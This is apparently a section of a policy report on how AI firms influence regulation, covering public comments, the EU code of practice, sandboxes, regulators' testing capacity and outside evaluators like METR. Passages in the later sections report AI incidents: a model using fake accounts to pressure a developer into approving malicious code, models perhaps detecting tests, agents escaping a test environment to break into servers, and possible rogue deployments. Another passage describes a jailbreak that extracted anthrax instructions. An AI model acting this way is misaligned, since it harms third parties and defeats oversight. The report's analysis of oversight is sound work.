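About half of the business comments on AI cited something the business itself had produced, and other commenters cited their own work about as often. Tran and colleagues had expected businesses to do this more than others, because an earlier study of food companies' submissions on public health had found that pattern. Just 38 organisations made 55% of all the self-citations. Of these, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses.

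The one difference in what firms cited was that, when they referred to their own research, more of the citations were to preprints, papers that hadn't been peer reviewed when they were cited. The share was 64% for firms, 49% for civil society groups and 39% for universities. An official who relies on a firm's preprint is trusting the firm's account of its own experiment, with no guarantee that anyone else has checked it. However, the 64% is only 75 citations out of 117, and a few prolific firms could account for many of them. AI researchers of all kinds also publish preprints, which made up 42% of all the research citations in the comments. More than two-fifths of the cited preprints later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue.

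Information capture depends on volume, so comparing comments of equal length also leaves out one way a firm can supply more information. The researchers estimate that a comment twice as long cites about 2.4 times as many sources, so a firm that writes twice as much as a university cites roughly as many sources. Businesses also sent 709 of the 2,664 comments, more than any other group. A firm that hoped to overwhelm officials might well do it in the appended reports, which the researchers left out.

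Trade associations often speak for the same firms, but they cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which the company describes its experience and its association makes the legal arguments.

Counting citations misses the most valuable information that firms have. If the triage vendor writes that its tool failed in 2% of cases, it has nothing to cite because the data is unpublished. If it leaves out the trials that went badly, its comment gets shorter and cites even less. A firm that discloses selectively is therefore likely to cite few sources, as is a firm that has little to say.

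Tran and colleagues suspect that the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking" may be a way to delay regulation, because they find those calls hard to square with its thinly sourced comments. But companies responding to a request for information may only need to describe what they have learned from building a system, and they can do that honestly without citing sources. The researchers also describe civil society groups as "honest brokers" who widen the range of options, because these groups cite many kinds of source. However, a group could cite many sources that all support the same option, and the data don't record which options a comment favours.

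The researchers chose dockets (the public files on a proposal or request) to which the government had responded, often with guidance or a report. Many of these dockets have never led to a regulation, so nobody can yet use the data to check whether the final texts followed the universities' evidence or the firms' requests. The study also has no data on private meetings or demonstrations.

### Influence before and beyond the comments

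For the earlier *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about the industry's influence in the United States, including those less visible routes, and counted how many experts mentioned each route.

| Channel | Experts who raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, which affects the problems that government takes up | 15 |
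| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture, for example through research funding | 10 |
| Information management, which affects what officials get to know | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

Public comments are only one form of advocacy, so the comment study covers only part of what worried these experts. The channel they raised most often operates before an agency asks for comments. About half of them mentioned information management, the channel closest to informational bias.

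The counts measure how widely experts share a concern, which may differ from how much each channel matters. Experts tend to mention what they have seen or read about, and a company's decision to withhold a failed test is hard to see. The seventeen interviewees were also chosen for their expertise, so their answers can't be used to estimate anything about policy in general. The interviews are most useful for suggesting where to look.

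Wei and colleagues' experts mainly feared that capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that put too much weight on some goals. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench the largest companies, which have the most to gain from shaping them. He would have courts mostly apply general law on fraud, contracts and injuries instead. If he is right, a strict rule could favour Google if it was harder on Google's smaller rivals. A researcher testing the fourth premise therefore has to say which firms the rules are thought to favour.

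### The EU code of practice, from draft to final text

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the best documented of the AI rules that have had several public drafts. The EU's AI Act of 2024 describes in broad terms the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models, and the code sets out how to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign have a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act.

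The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of the code. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the working groups and wrote the text. Nearly 1,000 participants signed up, among them companies, academics and civil society groups. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the Commission released the final version on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late.

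Companies that develop general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs. The Commission justified this by saying that these companies would have to apply the code. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, objected in an April 2025 report that the workshops gave the largest technology companies privileged access. Other participants could send written comments and attend large online meetings, where they voted on the questions they wanted the chairs to answer.

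The safety chapter, which applies only to the most powerful models, changed in several ways.

| Subject | Early drafts | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | Among the risks that every developer must assess | No longer among the four named risks, though developers must consider effects on fundamental rights when they look for others |
| Measuring compliance | Performance indicators for many commitments (December 2024) | No such indicators |
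| Outside evaluation | Independent experts assess the model's risks | Still required, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe, and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator |

The four risks that remained on the list are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI.

Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that the code and the Act might slow AI in Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral also signed, while xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, described the code as designed with stakeholders and suited to their needs.

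Critics thought the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suited the companies too well. In March 2025, several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that the code's third draft made the assessment of some risks voluntary, contrary to what legislators had agreed. The Future Society, a non-profit that took part in the drafting, complained about late changes. It objected, among other things, that the AI Office would get a company's full safety report on a model only when the model was already going on the market.

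The code moved towards what companies wanted on some points, but it is much less clear that their information caused this. They gained the most on discrimination, where they had no great advantage in knowledge because outside researchers can test a released model for it fairly well. Companies know far more than anyone else about what unreleased models can do, but the code kept the duty to bring in outside evaluators there.

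Bargaining power explains this pattern better. A voluntary code needs signatures, and a company can threaten not to sign without telling the drafters anything new about its models. The political setting had also changed, with the US government opposing the code and the Commission making simpler rules for business a priority. There was also a legal argument, possibly correct, that a code can't demand more than the law behind it. Under the standard Carpenter and Moss propose, a critic would have to explain which risks belonged on the list and then show that companies' actions had removed them from it. The published drafts make the second task easier than usual, but much of the evidence would be in the closed workshops.

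### The EU's AI sandboxes

The AI Act also requires each member state to have at least one AI sandbox, either its own or one shared with other states. The deadline is now 2 August 2027, a year later than it used to be, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*. The law that moved it was published on 24 July 2026, nine days before the old deadline, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

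In August 2025, only Spain had a regulatory sandbox running, and 16 of the 27 EU member states hadn't announced any plans for one, according to a count cited in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Marcelin, 2026).

Under Article 57, a company goes through three stages:

1. **Plan.** The company and the national authority agree what it will develop or test, for how long and with what safeguards. The plan can include tests in real conditions.
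2. **Supervision.** The authority gives guidance and looks for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If nothing can reduce a serious risk enough, it can stop the test.
3. **Exit.** The authority writes a report on what happened and what it learned. The company can use the report as evidence that it complies with the Act, and the bodies that check compliance must take it "positively into account".

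The authority writes the exit report, so it has more control over that report than the British regulator had over the case studies in the AI Airlock. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act, which gives it a reason to admit problems. It must still pay for any damage it causes.

Regulatory learning is only one of the five objectives the Article gives the authority. The others include innovation, competitiveness and faster access to the market. The authority must also use its discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation". An official who finds a serious flaw in a promising start-up's product will have to weigh the flaw against that instruction, and the exit report may help the start-up sell the product.

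Outsiders will see less than the authority does. An exit report becomes public only if both the company and the authority explicitly agree. Even the Commission and the board of national representatives need the company's agreement to read it. Authorities must publish annual reports on their sandboxes, or at least abstracts of them, covering incidents and lessons learned. But an abstract could easily leave out which product caused which incident.

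This arrangement weakens the pressure to disclose. If the company alone decided whether to publish, outsiders who knew it had been in a sandbox could treat an unpublished report as bad news. Because the authority can also refuse, they can't tell which of the two blocked publication. Suppose results are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and authorities block a fifth of the reports for reasons unrelated to the results. The arithmetic is then the same as in Dye's model, where a fifth of vendors had no trial to disclose. Companies with results below about 0.31 can keep their reports private, and outsiders can't distinguish them from companies whose authority refused. Authorities could fix this simply by publishing a list of the reports they had been willing to release.

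The European Commission's *Article 58* gives the 2024 version of the rules for running the sandboxes, which the 2026 law has since amended. That version tells the Commission to set common rules on who can enter, how they apply and how they leave. Any company that meets fair and public criteria can take part, the authority must answer an application within three months, and small companies normally pay nothing. The sandboxes should also help develop tools for measuring accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which might let officials run more tests of their own.

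Under the same article, authorities should also involve others. The examples include certification bodies, standards organisations, research laboratories and individual researchers, but not patients or consumer groups, although the list is open-ended. This would be a real gap for the triage tool, because emergency patient triage is a high-risk use under the Act and the people waiting in the emergency department bear the risk.

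Marcelin reports a worry that companies will pick the country with the least demanding sandbox. Article 58 makes this worry more serious because it requires participation to have the same legal effects across the EU. If one authority wrote generous exit reports, checkers in the other 26 countries would have to treat them as favourably as reports from a strict authority. The Commission published a draft of its common rules in December 2025. The rules could limit the problem if they specify what a test must include.

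The timetable may affect the content of the rules more than any of this. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027. If a sandbox opens at the August 2027 deadline, its first annual report won't be due until August 2028, eight months after those duties take effect. The reports are supposed to recommend amendments where relevant, so the sandbox's lessons could still change the rules, but they will come too late to influence the rules as they first apply.

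Spain started early enough to avoid this. Its sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, and Marcelin says that experience enabled the Spanish authority to publish compliance guidelines that December. The guidelines are the closest thing so far to a public rule document that came out of an AI sandbox. However, they explain the law without changing it, and Marcelin doesn't identify which advice came from the tests.

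### The recommendation of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, EU governments also agreed a recommendation on sandboxes in general. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that, under the recommendation, countries should set clear conditions for entry, liability, confidentiality and exit, and have procedures for stopping experiments that could cause harm. The recommendation also encourages shared guidance on evaluating sandboxes, which could help correct the habit of measuring only what happened to the firms.

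The recommendation isn't binding, and it probably doesn't apply to the AI Act's sandboxes. The Commission's announcement, reproduced in Europalov's *Rekommandasjon om felles regler for å støtte europeisk innovasjon* (2026), limits the proposal to areas that EU legislation on sandboxes doesn't yet cover.

*National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) calls the proposal a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. This could work well where a rule is out of date. But companies usually apply to a sandbox because a rule is in their way, so the tests will produce far more evidence about rules that are too strict than about rules that are missing. If legislators used sandboxes mainly to decide what to simplify, the law would gradually come to favour firms, even if every test were honest and every official competent.

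### A federal sandbox for the United States

A bill in the US Senate would write this kind of selection into law. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let a company that develops or uses AI ask to have a federal rule waived or modified.

The company would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, describe the benefits and risks of its product, and explain how it would limit any harm. The agency responsible for the rule would normally have 90 days to decide. The White House office could overturn a refusal. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it for up to ten years in total. The office would report to Congress on the waivers each year, so that Congress could consider changing or repealing the waived rules.

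Cruz argues that agencies wrote many of their rules before modern AI existed, and that companies need room to try products if the United States is to stay ahead of China. The health regulator's dilemma lends this some support, because a rule that requires a clinician to check every output may be unnecessary for an excellent triage tool, and nobody could lawfully test that without a waiver. Companies would have to report harm and follow every rule they hadn't asked to have waived. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already called for sandboxes, on the condition that participants share data and results openly.

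Public Citizen, a consumer group, opposed the bill, arguing that it would let companies test products on the public without the usual protections. It also disputed that regulation is holding AI companies back, citing their high valuations. The power to overturn refusals is another problem. If a drug regulator refused a waiver for safety reasons, a small office could overrule it, even though few of the office's staff would know the product and they would probably be relying on the company's application.

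Ten years is also a long time for a test. By then hospitals would have built their routines around the product, and ending the waiver would be disruptive whatever the evidence showed. Canada's crypto platforms stayed on temporary waivers for years under a much less generous scheme.

The annual report could bias the law toward fewer rules. It would tell Congress which rules companies had been excused from and what happened as a result. Companies that want exemptions have a strong incentive to gather evidence that a rule is unnecessary, but nobody would have a similar incentive to show that another rule is needed. Congress could correct for this by requiring the report to cover new harms that no existing rule addresses.

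### Utah's agreements with companies

Utah's legislature passed a law on AI in 2024 and set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can sign agreements that temporarily relax a rule or reduce a penalty for one company. The office also studies selected topics and reports to legislators on what the law should say. *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) describes officials as using these trials to learn where the state might need more regulation.

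The office's first subject was mental health. In late 2024 it made an agreement with ElizaChat, a company developing an AI chat app to support teenagers. The company couldn't be sure when a conversation with the app would count as therapy, which only licensed professionals may provide. The agreement gave the company 30 days to correct a violation before the state imposed a penalty.

Within months, in early 2025, the legislature passed H.B. 452, which took effect that May. The law requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI, restricts advertising in their conversations, and bans companies from selling or sharing users' health information, with some exceptions. Companies that write, file and follow a detailed safety policy get a defence against certain claims.

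This looks like a case against the fourth premise. The state worked closely with a company and then imposed new duties on its whole industry, including limits on two obvious ways to make money. The law doesn't read like a list of industry requests, though a company might welcome the legal defence, and a careful one might also welcome rules that burden careless rivals.

The case is weaker evidence that sandboxes teach regulators, because the law followed the agreement so soon that the app could hardly have produced many results. The office had also consulted mental health professionals and researchers, and published advice on good practice. Officials can think through disclosure, advertising and privacy without watching anyone use the product. The agreement may have helped by showing them what a company found unclear in the existing law.

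Regulators could learn more from a later agreement. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and leaves out riskier ones such as opioid painkillers. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the AI can renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor approving each one.

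This is much better evidence than a demonstration, because the patients are real and the company can't pick the easy ones from among those who apply. But even if the doctors found no mistakes in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or 1,200 mistakes in every 100,000 renewals. The first 250 are also weak evidence of what happens later, if the company updates its model or patients learn which answers get them their drugs.

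The American Medical Association's chief executive warned that AI without doctors' input could put patients at risk. The association has expertise, but its members also stand to lose work to products like Doctronic's, so officials should somewhat discount both its warnings and Doctronic's assurances. Officials could learn more from the reviewing doctors' corrections, provided that the state receives each one and that those doctors don't depend on the company for their pay.

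If Utah later writes a general rule on AI prescribing, Doctronic's records will probably be the best local evidence. A rule based on them would reflect one company's patients, drugs and safeguards. The state could reduce this problem by signing agreements with several companies and requiring each to record errors in the same way.

### The FCA's AI schemes

Britain's financial regulator reports that 37% of recent applications to its existing sandbox and a related advice service involved AI, up from 31% in 2025 (FCA, 2026). About 70% of sandbox applications come from firms no more than two years old. Officials who learned about AI only from these applicants would know a lot about start-ups and much less about the large banks that hold most people's money.

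The FCA has added two schemes for AI. The Supercharged Sandbox gives firms that are still experimenting a controlled place to do it. Its second group runs from 13 July 2026 until the end of the year, according to the FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox*, which reports 199 applications. The chip maker NVIDIA and the technology company NayaOne support the scheme.

According to the FCA, Anthropic gives the participants access to Claude, including the coding tool Claude Code, to speed up their work on products such as fraud detection and payments that an AI agent makes for a customer.

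This differs from a demonstration by Anthropic because the participants decide what to build and can discover faults that Anthropic would rather nobody saw. The FCA also supervises financial firms and doesn't write the rules for model developers. But the more the participants rely on Claude, the more the FCA's understanding of AI in finance will be based on Claude in particular. Officials may take its strengths for granted and miss faults that are common in cheaper models, which many firms will use instead. The FCA could test for this by having a few participants repeat their work with another company's model. Anthropic also gains potential customers, and perhaps some goodwill at a regulator whose views other parts of government will hear.

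The second scheme, AI Live Testing, is for firms ready to use AI with real customers. The FCA works with these firms alongside Advai, an AI testing specialist, and expects the project to inform its future approach to AI. A technical partner lets officials ask harder questions than they could without one. How much this helps depends on whether Advai can run its own tests on a firm's system or only advises on tests the firm runs.

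The FCA's recent publications still contain more about the firms than about what officials learned. Its blog post reports that around 71% of sandbox firms are still active and describes the types of product that applicants propose. It also states that the innovation services let the FCA test policy ideas and gather evidence on how rules work in practice, but it gives no example of an AI rule that changed as a result.

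### Who can check the results

The schemes differ in how much the regulator sees and in how much of it anyone else can examine.

| Scheme | What the regulator sees | What becomes public | Who else may look |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act sandboxes | Tests under an agreed plan, in real conditions if the plan includes them | Annual reports or abstracts, and exit reports if both sides agree | Other authorities whose laws apply, and the Commission if the company agrees |
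| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | The company's application and its reports of harm | A yearly report to Congress on waivers | The agency whose rule the company wants waived |
| Utah's agreements | What each agreement requires the company to report | The terms of agreements, and the office's findings for legislators | In the Doctronic pilot, the doctors who review early renewals |
| FCA Supercharged Sandbox | What participants build and report | Types of product and overall figures | Companies that supply the technology, and industry guests at a showcase |
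| FCA AI Live Testing | Firms' preparations and their use of AI with customers | The names of participants and general descriptions | The technical partner, Advai |

The outsiders in the last column are mostly other officials, suppliers and people from the industry. None of these schemes gives a rival or a patients' group the right to see the raw results or rerun the test, even if the rival suspects the test was too easy or the group suspects the company left out its worst cases. In a US rulemaking, by contrast, anyone can read a company's comment and respond to it.

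## Technical capacity of the regulator's own

Officials who run their own tests don't have to trust a company's results. The health regulator could try the triage tool on hospital records that the vendor has never seen. How much this helps depends on how good the test is, and on what the vendor does once it knows the test is coming.

### The triage tool, tested twice

When the regulator relied only on a demonstration the vendor designed, it chose the light rule 60% of the time and was wrong in 30% of cases. Suppose the regulator now runs its own test after each demonstration, and the test passes 90% of safe tools and 20% of unsafe ones. As before, 30% of tools are safe, and the regulator chooses the light rule if a tool is at least 50% likely to be safe.

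If the vendor keeps its old demonstration, half the tools that pass it are unsafe, and the regulator's test catches most of those. Light rules fall to 33% and mistakes to 9%. The vendor can do better than this by redesigning its demonstration:

1. It works out what the regulator's test does to the odds that a tool is safe. A pass multiplies them by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. A fail multiplies them by 0.1/0.8, which means dividing them by 8.
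2. If the demonstration has already convinced officials that a tool is 8/9 likely to be safe, a fail brings them down to exactly 50%, and they still choose the light rule. If they think it only 2/11 likely, a pass brings them up to exactly 50%.
3. The vendor's best demonstration therefore leaves officials at one of these two figures and never in between. It passes about 49.5% of safe tools and 2.7% of unsafe ones.

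For every 1,000 tools, this gives:

| Result | Safe tools | Unsafe tools | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the demonstration | 149 | 19 | Light |
| Fails the demonstration, passes the regulator's test | 136 | 136 | Light |
| Fails both | 15 | 545 | Strict |

The regulator chooses the light rule for 440 tools, or 44%. It is too lax with 155 of them and too strict with 15 others, so it is wrong in 17% of cases. If it ignored the redesigned demonstration and used only its own test, it would choose the light rule for 41% of tools and still be wrong in 17% of cases. The demonstration therefore gets the vendor a few more light rules without making the regulator more accurate.

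Even a poor test helps. Suppose the regulator's test passes 60% of safe tools and 40% of unsafe ones. It would be useless on its own, because a tool that passed would still be only 39% likely to be safe. But the vendor wants light rules even if its tool fails the regulator's test, so it makes its own demonstration strict enough that 60% of the tools that pass are safe. The share of tools given light rules then falls to 50%, and the share of mistakes to 20%, although the regulator's test never changes a decision. Agrell and Gautier reached a similar conclusion about expertise that a regulator seldom uses. An agency short of money may stop running the test because it never changes a decision, and the vendor can then return to its easier demonstration.

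These figures assume that the two tests go wrong for unrelated reasons. If both leave out patients who can't describe their symptoms, an unsafe tool that passes one will probably pass the other.

### Five things a regulator needs

Independent technical capacity is the ability to produce or check evidence without relying on the firm's account. It has five parts, and the regulator's test of the triage tool could fail if any of them were missing.

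| Part | What it is for | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Designing the test and interpreting the result | The test leaves out the hard cases, or the tool recognizes it |
| Computing power | Running enough cases | Rare failures don't show up |
| Access | Testing the version that hospitals will use | The vendor supplies a version prepared for the test |
| Legal power | Testing whether or not the vendor agrees | The vendor declines |
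| Freedom to publish | Letting courts, legislators and critics see the grounds for a rule | Officials know the result but can't defend a rule based on it |

If the vendor can supply a version that always passes, a pass gives the regulator no information, and the regulator is again wrong in 30% of cases, no matter how good its staff and computers are.

A regulator without legal power may be unable to get the vendor to agree to the second test, which cuts the vendor's chance of a light rule from 60% to 44%. Officials also learn nothing from a refusal. In this example the vendor doesn't know whether its own tool is safe, so a vendor with a safe tool has just as much reason to refuse as one with an unsafe tool. A regulator with the power to make the test a condition of the light rule can solve this, because the vendor would rather have a 44% chance of a light rule than no chance.

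### Public bodies that test AI

Britain has put the most money into staff and computing. The AI Security Institute, a research organisation within a government department, says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources. In an August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, it calls itself the largest and best-funded team of its kind in the world. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report in The Star, describes how four of the institute's experts used a custom algorithm to get anthrax instructions from a chatbot that had refused to give them.

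The institute has also published findings that reflect badly on the companies it works with. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model used fake accounts during one of the institute's tests to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. The institute and Anthropic agreed that this was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested. A regulator that relied only on the company would have heard just one of these explanations. The test also shows that a public tester can cause harm, since the developer was not part of the experiment.

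The institute isn't a regulator and lacks legal power. It gets models before release through what it calls close collaborations with AI companies. It also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose models it might have to criticize.

The American centre, CAISI, also depends on voluntary access and has had much less money. Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI's 40 or more evaluations show that companies will cooperate with a tester that can't block a launch, but not what would happen if a result threatened to delay a major product.

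The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers that the British and American bodies lack. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

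| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | More than 125 staff of all kinds in 2025, within the Commission's budget |
| How it gets access | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement, or by formal demand |
| If a company refuses | It can't insist | It can't insist | The Commission can fine the company |
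| Role in rules | Informs ministers and allied governments | Informs the administration and serves as industry's contact point | Enforces the Act's duties on general-purpose models |

The EU office probably has the hardest job, because its staff must write guidance and enforce the law as well as evaluate models. If too few of them could design a test, the office's power to demand a model would be of little use. Britain has people who can design tests but lacks the power to demand a model. A merger of the two would have nearly everything on the list of five, except perhaps the freedom to publish, because most of what companies hand over under either arrangement is confidential.

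### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had strong legal powers but still lost track of what it was approving. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

The FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft, but it had long delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, who were supposed to act on its behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. About 1,500 people did this work, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. During development, Boeing made MCAS several times more powerful than in the original design, and FAA officials responsible for pilot training didn't know. A House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes reported in 2020 that a Boeing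 test pilot in a 2012 simulator test took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. According to the committee, some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about this test, but nobody told the agency.

Von Knebel blames the disasters on an arrangement in which Boeing was in effect regulating itself. That describes the oversight fairly, but delegation was not the only cause. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A larger FAA staff might have been deceived too, but it would have had more chances to notice that the system had changed, which would have given it a reason to use its power to demand the test data.

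The FAA also had a serious argument for delegation. Its acting head told the Senate in March 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Congress kept delegation, but in December 2020 it required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and gave the FAA more say over which company employees may act for it. This cheaper remedy leaves routine checks to the firm and keeps enough experts in the agency to examine whatever is new or has changed, but it works only if someone at the agency can tell which parts those are.

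The case is a warning for AI because software changes much faster than aircraft. If the triage vendor's staff certified each update for the health regulator, officials might approve a tool that advises clinicians and find a year later that it was discharging patients.

### The office that Congress closed

Legislators can lose capacity too. Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give it technical advice that didn't come from the executive branch or industry. The office had no power over anyone, but its reports could still be unwelcome. In 1984, for example, a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter concluded that the prospect of a near-perfect shield against nuclear missiles was too remote to base policy on. In 1995, a new Republican majority stopped funding the office, which cost roughly $20 million a year.

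The office's closure is at most part of the reason House members learned about ChatGPT from the head of the company that made it, at a dinner in 2023. Congress still had its research service and its auditors, who set up a larger science and technology team in 2019, and it had also cut its own committees' staff in the year it closed the office. Nobody can say how differently members would have handled AI if the office had stayed open. But the closure does show that an advisory body is vulnerable when its budget depends on the people it may annoy, as is any AI testing body that a government can defund or rename.

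### Evaluators who depend on the firm

Where public bodies lack access, non-profit evaluators have sometimes got further. METR has worked with Anthropic on very different terms within a single year.

| METR's work in 2026 | What it could see | What the companies could do |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | Their most capable internal models, with the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how they used AI | Leave without anyone being told, and remove private information |
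| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact the review, though Anthropic did neither |
| Assessment of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research, November | Extensive internal data | Redact private information, which removed most of the strongest evidence |

The October review shows what an outside reader can add even with little access. Jurkovic and colleagues examined Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that its models might pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods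 would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

A regulator that received only the conclusion, "low", would have missed most of this. The risk may stay low when a better model arrives if strong safeguards are the reason it is low, but if the reason is that the model isn't capable enough, the next model could change the conclusion within months.

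Still, Jurkovic and colleagues could assess only what the company had chosen to write down. They describe the review as relatively lightweight. They made small changes after hearing from Anthropic, none of which altered a conclusion. An evaluator who knows the company can veto the text may also soften it without being asked, and a list of redactions would not show this.

METR has been unusually open about this pressure. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the pilot with four companies, explains that METR's work relies on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected how it designed the exercise and how hard it resisted redactions. In some cases, METR left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, though a regulator would want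 such comparisons when deciding where to send its inspectors. Because any company could leave silently, readers can't know whether a fifth one started and withdrew, which is the same problem as in Dye's model.

In return, METR got enough access to report something that no company had an obvious interest in publicizing. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made those deployments hard to shut down.

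Having to show material to an outsider can also improve a company's own knowledge. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This is all the company's own account, but it had little to gain from admitting its first search was incomplete.

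### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on the employees who answer their questions. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. By 1 October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

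OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason for the dismissals. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further detail. Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and he described that communication as part of his job. The researchers' letter said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the three were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

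Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages and the policies. A company is entitled to punish employees who leak secrets, even to a respected non-profit, and an evaluator that received leaked material would find it harder to get access again. But the effect on other employees may be similar whichever account is true. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes the letter's claim, made to OpenAI's safety committees, that communications about the firing had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". If the staff who know where the problems are become more cautious, an evaluator could keep all its formal access and still learn less.

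A company could reduce the problem by listing in a written agreement what employees may tell an evaluator and promising not to punish them for it. A law would be stronger, because a company can change its own policies.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that financial regulators place inside banks.

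Anthropic started with METR the next month. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six METR staff moved in and that the company can't veto their conclusions. It can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). When Anthropic redacted METR's November assessment of the company's research, METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to disclose the redactions. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers who might have interpreted it differently from METR couldn't see it.

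Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to give up the audit.

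The comparison with banks supports Gyges on the main point. A bank supervisor works for the state, and the bank can't make the supervisor leave. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) itself lists independence among an evaluator's requirements, including holding no equity in the company. That addresses money, but not who controls the evaluator's access.

Companies can also influence supervisors who have legal powers. A 2009 review by the finance professor David Beim, commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that the bank's supervisors had been too deferential to the firms they were stationed in. People who spend every day in a company's offices learn a lot about it, but they also come to share its views. Rotating supervisors would limit this influence, but they would know less about each company.

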